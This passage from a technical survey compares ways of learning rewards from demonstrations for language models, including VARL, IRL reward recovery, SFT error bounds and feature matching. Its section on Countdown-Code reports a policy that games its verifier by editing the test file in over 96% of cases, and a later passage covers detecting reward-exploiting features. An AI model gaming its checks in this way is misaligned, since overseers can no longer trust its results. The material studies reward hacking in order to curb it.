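
VARL, the method of Damani and colleagues, restricts what the discriminator has to learn by multiplying its score by the verifier's verdict:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the verifier}\,]\cdot D(x,\phi(y))$$

The function $\phi$ selects what the discriminator receives, such as the corrected program without the reasoning that led to it. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however much it resembles the expert's, so the discriminator only has to score the style of answers that pass. The discriminator's score must not be negative, because a correct answer in the wrong style would then get a lower reward than a wrong answer. Log-odds can be negative, so VARL uses the discriminator's probability instead.

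In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed bugs in Python programs. Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite being prompted not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with small edits like those of human programmers. The discriminator had captured the editing style of the demonstrations, which the verifier's tests could not measure.

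An experiment with stories shows how much the learned reward depends on $\phi$. The policy learned from 25,000 human-written stories posted on Reddit, and the "verifier" was a language model that compared each generated story with a human one. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues then had another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summary. Training became more stable, and the policy received more reward from the verifier.

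When the discriminator reads summaries instead of full stories, VARL's stories beat human ones in 22% of comparisons, up from 2% for the starting model. Training without the discriminator scored slightly higher but produced much less varied stories, more than half of which had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. However, the discriminator can no longer detect clumsy sentences that the summary leaves out. R-AIRL's corrupted traces are another way to stop a discriminator from relying on style.

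### Can a discriminator stop cheating?

The third test of VARL was Countdown-Code, in which the policy can cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. The verifier accepts the edited file, so cheating earns full reward. After training with the verifier alone, the policy cheated in over 96% of cases, even when it started from an SFT model and training included a KL penalty for moving away from that model. A cheating answer shares most of its tokens with an honest one, so the penalty is nearly the same for both. With VARL, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

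The formula for the ideal discriminator shows why the policy stopped gaining from cheating. If 90% of the policy's accepted answers cheat, against 10% of the demonstrations, the discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell quickly. When Damani and colleagues added the verifier's and discriminator's rewards instead of multiplying them, the policy could still gain from cheating, because cheating answers kept the verifier's full mark.

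But the same formula doesn't explain the final rate of 1%. At that rate, an ideal discriminator would score a cheating answer at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, and an accepted honest one at about 0.48. The reward would then favor more cheating until the policy matched the 10% in the demonstrations. The real discriminator evidently did not measure these frequencies exactly, which happened to help in this case. If half the demonstrations had cheated, the method would have had no way to mark cheating as wrong.

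### Recovering the reward of a trained model

Nobody knows a human expert's true reward, so a reward learned from human experts can't be checked against it. If the expert is instead a language model trained with RLHF, its reward model is available for comparison. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Insights from the Inverse*, using two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original one. The reward they recovered is a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

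The learned reward classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, slightly better than the original reward. This is a warning sign, because an exact copy of the original would make the same mistakes. The difference may come from the training sentences, which Joselowitz and colleagues drew from a pool of 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences in a public dataset, to represent perfect demonstrations. The experiment is therefore more like training a toxicity classifier on labelled data than working out what a particular model was trained to do.

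They also retrained the original models on the recovered rewards and measured how likely the new models were to produce toxic text.

| Training | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with a reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The recovered reward worked as well as the original, within the margins of error. Only the smaller model provides much evidence of this, since RLHF barely reduced the larger model's toxicity with either reward.

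The 60 rounds of training produced 60 versions of the recovered reward, and several classified sentences about equally well despite giving them very different scores. Some gave large positive scores to non-toxic sentences, and others gave large negative scores to toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues interpret these as different human preferences that an engineer could choose between, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the behaviour a reward leads to, so scores of 10 and 0 are equivalent to scores of 0 and −10. Only differences in the size of the gap between toxic and non-toxic scores, or in how the rewards rank particular sentences, could reflect different preferences.

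### What later work found

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tries to reduce this ambiguity by focusing on pairs of outputs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method trains a second linear layer on these pairs alone and requires a larger margin between the two scores. In detoxification experiments, retraining on the resulting reward reduced toxicity more than standard IRL did, and nearly as much as the true reward.

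Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra margins leave fewer rewards that fit. This guarantee is limited because, if a reward already ranks a pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a large enough number satisfies any margin without changing any rankings. Requiring a margin between two equally good outputs can also exclude the true reward.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares recovered and true rewards more directly. For each prompt, its reward model receives one answer from the RLHF-trained model and several from the original model, and has to pick out the RLHF-trained model's answer. The best possible score for this task is $\log(\pi_E/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi_E$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ the original. If RLHF reached its optimum, this equals the true reward divided by $\beta$, again up to a constant for each prompt. In the experiments,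 the recovered reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. Policies trained on the recovered reward performed about as well as the RLHF-trained models, winning 48–52% of their comparisons.

This is the best evidence so far that IRL can recover a language model's reward, but the conditions were ideal. The expert was trained to maximise a reward with a KL penalty, and the researchers could sample from the exact model it started from. Neither condition holds when the expert is a person writing a poem or a proof.

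Beigi and colleagues also looked for shortcuts inside the recovered reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature adds a known amount to the reward, as in PARED, but people name the features afterwards by reading the answers that activate them most. The method flags features that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual to the reward for answers already known to exploit it, such as padded ones. The flagged features identified exploitative answers with over 90% precision. The method can trace the cause of a shortcut only after someone has noticed the shortcut and collected examples of it.

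## When is the loop better than simpler uses of the same demonstrations?

SFT and the IRL loop start from the same demonstrations, but SFT needs much less compute. A reward model fitted to those demonstrations can't contain more information about the expert than they do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling from the policy adds no information either, because the same reward model scores the samples. A robot can learn how the world responds to its actions, but in text the result of appending a token is already known. It is therefore unclear why the loop would ever beat SFT.

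### Do copying errors grow with length?

The classical argument for the loop is that copying errors compound under SFT, which never trains the policy to continue its own text after a mistake. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell derived a worst-case bound on this effect.

Suppose each token can earn one point, the policy makes a mistake on one token in 10,000, and every token after the first mistake is wrong. An output of 1,000 tokens then has nearly a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and the first one comes about halfway through on average, so the expected loss is about 48 points. If mistakes didn't lead to others, the expected loss would be 0.1 points. At 2,000 tokens it is about 187 points, because the loss grows almost with the square of the length when mistakes do lead to others. Training on the policy's own outputs is a natural remedy, since the reward also applies to what the policy writes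 after a mistake.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that SFT can avoid this growth altogether. Suppose one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies is exactly the expert's, the expert always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and an output's total reward lies between 0 and $R$. With $n$ demonstrations and probability at least $1-\delta$, the SFT policy's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

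$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the length of the output. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether the outputs have ten tokens or 10,000.

The proof compares whole outputs. SFT maximises the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which is the log-probability of the whole output, so more demonstrations make the policy less likely to depart from the expert anywhere. The two texts are identical up to the first departure, so checking either one for it gives the same result. In effect, the error rate per token falls as the demonstrations get longer, while the classical calculation holds it fixed.

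The result holds only if the policy uses the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does, and the reward doesn't grow with length, as it would if every token earned a point. If experts vary their answers, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, although length still doesn't matter if each output gets a single score. The bound is also little help in estimating how much data a large model needs. If every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a candidate, it would take about 90 billion demonstrations to bring the bound below 1.

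In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks were no harder to copy. But when they trained transformers on a text task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the copies got worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. Their theorems also don't rule out an advantage for IRL, because the theorems compare SFT with methods that query the expert during training. Foster and colleagues note that other work has found a weaker dependence on length for IRL when the effects of actions are known, as they are in text.

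The condition most likely to fail is that the policy can represent the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with length again when the policy can't. Even if some available policy is close to the expert, SFT may choose one that is further away by a factor proportional to the length. Any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this limitation.

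A statistical method can avoid this growth, but it requires a min–max optimisation that Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical. The IRL loop is also a min–max problem, but the method's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm, including the loop, can avoid the growth entirely in the worst case.

Compounding errors are therefore a reason to consider alternatives to SFT mainly when the policy is much weaker than the expert. This was true in the rePIRL experiments, where cloning Claude's solutions made policies with 3 and 4 billion parameters worse.

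### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation that doesn't depend on compounding errors. They begin with a case where a reward model doesn't help. Suppose the rewards it can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of outputs under the policies the language model can represent. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability under the best-fitting policy, and reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus recovers that policy. They prove this for preference data and note that a similar argument applies to demonstrations.

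In practice, learning a reward and then training a policy on it usually works better than training the policy directly, even though engineers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same kind of network. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because a good reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, for example, checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than knowing which way to turn at every square.

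Neural networks seem to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, even when they could represent both. Fitting a reward first therefore tends to find a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, while direct training searches among all policies. Restricting direct training to those policies could give the same result, but nobody knows how to do that without fitting the reward first.

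This answers the sceptic's objection without requiring the reward to contain extra information. The reward adds the assumption that the expert's goal is simple to recognise.

Swamy and colleagues ran their main test on small Pythia models, using human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one version, they trained the policy on the preference pairs with DPO. In the other, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher for every fraction of the preference data they tried.

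Two further results fit the explanation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from the number of new samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that summaries are fairly easy to judge.

The explanation also predicts where the advantage should disappear. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which requires almost no planning, the reward model added about one point at most. Another test used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Checking a summary this way requires the human-written one, and a policy with access to that summary could simply copy it. The reward model added nothing in this test, although another pass of ordinary DPO still improved the score slightly.

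These tests cover only one task, and they also changed other things, including where the preference labels came from. They also used preferences rather than demonstrations. The two answers in a preference pair often come from similar models, so a simple rule that separates them probably relates to quality. But the simplest rule that separates an expert's answers from a policy's may be about length or formatting, and a reward model biased towards simple rules can learn that rule instead of quality.

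How easy it is to check an answer also depends on the model that checks it. rePIRL lost nearly all its advantage when its reward model was about half the size of the policy, and RAL needed a judge larger than its policy to match a verifier on multiplication.

If a reward helps because it is simpler to learn than a policy, it should help most when demonstrations are scarce, because direct training can learn the complicated policy too when it has enough of them. PARED's results with Qwen fit this prediction. Its policy, trained without SFT first, did better than the SFT policy with 500 demonstrations but worse with the full set.

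### A penalty in place of the loop

Some methods use ideas from IRL without generating any outputs during training. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method from control tasks, and found that it amounts to SFT with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\sum_t\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) + \lambda\big(V(s_t)+\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big]$$

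Here $s_t$ is the text before token $y_t$, $V$ is the value of a partial text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary SFT.

The values come from the language model's own logits, the raw numbers it assigns to every possible next token before calculating probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so SFT doesn't determine their overall level. The method uses that level as $V$. The expression inside the square is the reward that the policy implies for the token, up to a scaling factor, and the penalty keeps it small.

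Suppose $\gamma = 1$, the current text has a value of 1, the text with the expert's next token added has a value of 0.2, and the policy gives that token a probability of 45%. Since $\log 0.45$ is about −0.8, the expression is zero and there is no penalty. If training raises the probability to 90%, the expression becomes 0.69 unless the values also change. The penalty therefore links each token's probability to the logits at the next position, whereas SFT treats the two as separate predictions.

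If each prompt had one demonstration and every text had its own adjustable value, training could always bring the penalty to zero without changing any probability. The penalty's effect must therefore come from the network's inability to adjust all these values independently. In that respect, the penalty is more like a regulariser than a new source of feedback.

It did help in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters. On English-to-German translation, SFT scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. With the penalty, scores ranged from 33.7 to 35.7 for values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1. SFT was overfitting on this task. On school mathematics and summarisation with T5 models, performance improved only slightly, but the outputs were clearly more varied. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried adding an entropy bonus to SFT, which increased variety but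 lowered performance more.

For the largest T5 model, an update took 1.36 seconds with the penalty and 1.03 with SFT. Generating outputs for an online version would have added 1.82 seconds. With the smallest T5 model, training on generated outputs made the policy more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that accuracy barely improved because a model can't undo a token it has generated. In a toy problem, training on the policy's own behaviour raised the success rate by over 11% when the policy could return to the right path after a mistake, and made much less difference when it couldn't. But a reasoning model can correct itself in words, so generating outputs during training may help more for long reasoning traces than for these short outputs.

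Including a small share of generated outputs in training did improve the implied reward. For summaries, the rank correlation between total reward and word overlap with the reference was 0.64. For mathematics, the correlation between reward and correctness was only 0.17. Rewards calculated from an SFT model had correlations close to zero on both tasks.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces AVA, which uses a similar penalty but pushes the implied rewards towards the predictions of a separate output layer instead of towards zero. This layer predicts a mean and a spread for each token's reward. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, AVA won 58.1% of comparisons with SFT on general instructions and lost 34.7%. On mathematics it won 47.0% and lost 43.3%, so most of the benefit was on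 tasks without a single right answer.

### Fitting a reward once

Another way to save computation is to train an explicit reward model but never update it. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) did this with demonstrations written by GPT-4. It used GPT-2 as the policy for harmless answers and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpful ones.

A reward model trained simply to score the demonstrations above the initial model's answers can use any difference between them, and GPT-4 differs from a small Gemma model in word choice and formatting as well as helpfulness. Comparing the demonstrations with the SFT model's answers may be worse. SFT has already closed part of the gap in quality, so the remaining differences are more likely to be in style.

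Sun and van der Schaar therefore left the demonstrations out of the reward model's training. They used the SFT model's answers as positive examples and the initial model's as negative ones. The two models' answers are alike in most ways, so they differ mainly in what SFT changed. The reward model learns the direction of that change and can pick out answers that go further in it. It also only has to rank answers from the SFT model, which are like those it was trained on. In best-of-N sampling, this reward model did better than those trained on either of the other two comparisons.

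GPT-4 preferred the answers chosen by the new reward model to ordinary SFT answers in 93.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67.7% for harmlessness. This comparison favours the reward model, because best-of-N sampling gets many attempts. A fairer comparison is with a reward model trained on human preferences and used in the same way. Against that model, the new one won 42.2% of comparisons and lost 22.7% on harmlessness, but won 31.8% and lost 38.3% on helpfulness. As the judge, GPT-4 may have favoured the model trained on its own answers.

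The approach can't recover anything about the expert that SFT missed. An ideal classifier for this comparison would return $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model, and anyone with both models can calculate that directly. The approach can also exaggerate faults. For example, if SFT has taught the policy to pad its answers, the reward will tend to favour even more padding.

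### Matching features without learning a reward

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, keep the rollouts and drop the reward model. Like Abbeel and Ng, they train the policy to match the expert's average features, but they take the features from a language model instead of choosing them by hand. A frozen copy of the initial model reads each text, and the activity in three of its layers becomes the feature vector $\phi$. The policy writes $n$ continuations $y'_1, \dots, y'_n$ of the same text, and in the basic version continuation $j$ earns the reward

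$$r_j = 2\,\phi(y'_j)\cdot\Big(\phi(y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\phi(y'_k)\Big),$$

where $y$ is the expert's continuation. This is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are the expert's features minus the average for the policy's other continuations. The loop trains a discriminator to find such differences, whereas here they come from a subtraction. The weights still change with the policy, so a kind of continuation that the policy writes too often earns less.

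With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming questions, the method scored 54.8% on coding tests, compared with 48.3% for SFT and 53.5% for reinforcement learning with unit tests. When the model was trained on raw code, which has no tests to run, the method scored 54.8% and SFT scored 50.4%. Each score is the best that method reached over a range of settings.

The training continuations were only eight tokens long. This reduces computation, but eight tokens are too few to judge whether a long argument works. Jelassi and colleagues have tested the method only on short rollouts and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method also doesn't produce a reward model that could rank answers later.

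### Choosing a method

If a reliable verifier exists, it should usually provide the main reward. Training with a verifier beat RARO on Countdown and DeepMath. Demonstrations can still add what the verifier leaves out, such as the editing style in VARL or the step scores in rePIRL.

Without a verifier, SFT is the sensible first method to try, especially if the demonstrations contain everything the policy has to write and the policy is capable of writing it. On RAL's chemical formulae, SFT beat every form of reinforcement learning tested. It also works well when good answers are similar. In Sun and van der Schaar's experiments, SFT scored higher than the demonstrations when trained on harmless answers, but lower when trained on helpful answers, which were more varied. If SFT overfits or its outputs become too uniform, the penalty from inverse soft Q-learning is easy to try next.

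A reward fitted once is suitable for choosing among finished answers. Training against it for long is risky because the policy may exploit the reward's errors, as happened with length in PARED and GAD. For chat, a single round of sampling followed by DPO, as in SODA, is an alternative to refitting the reward and takes less compute.

Preference labels are worth collecting when people can recognise a good answer but can't write one, or when the available experts keep making the same mistake. They also help when a reward model could distinguish the expert's answers from the policy's by style alone, because annotators can compare two answers from the same policy. When both demonstrations and preference labels are available, AIHF can combine them.

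The case for the full loop is strongest when the demonstrations leave out the reasoning, no verifier is available, and a good answer is much easier to recognise than to produce. On Countdown, for example, RARO taught a policy to search, which SFT on bare answers couldn't do. The case is weaker when the demonstrations already include the reasoning. R-AIRL usually beat SFT on such data, but it required training a second model.

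Even in the favourable case, the loop needs a judge that can distinguish good answers from imitations, and an independent measure of quality to decide when to stop. For poetry, that measure was GPT-5's evaluation. Someone with a judge that good could also use it to compare the policy's answers directly, and should test that option before building the loop.
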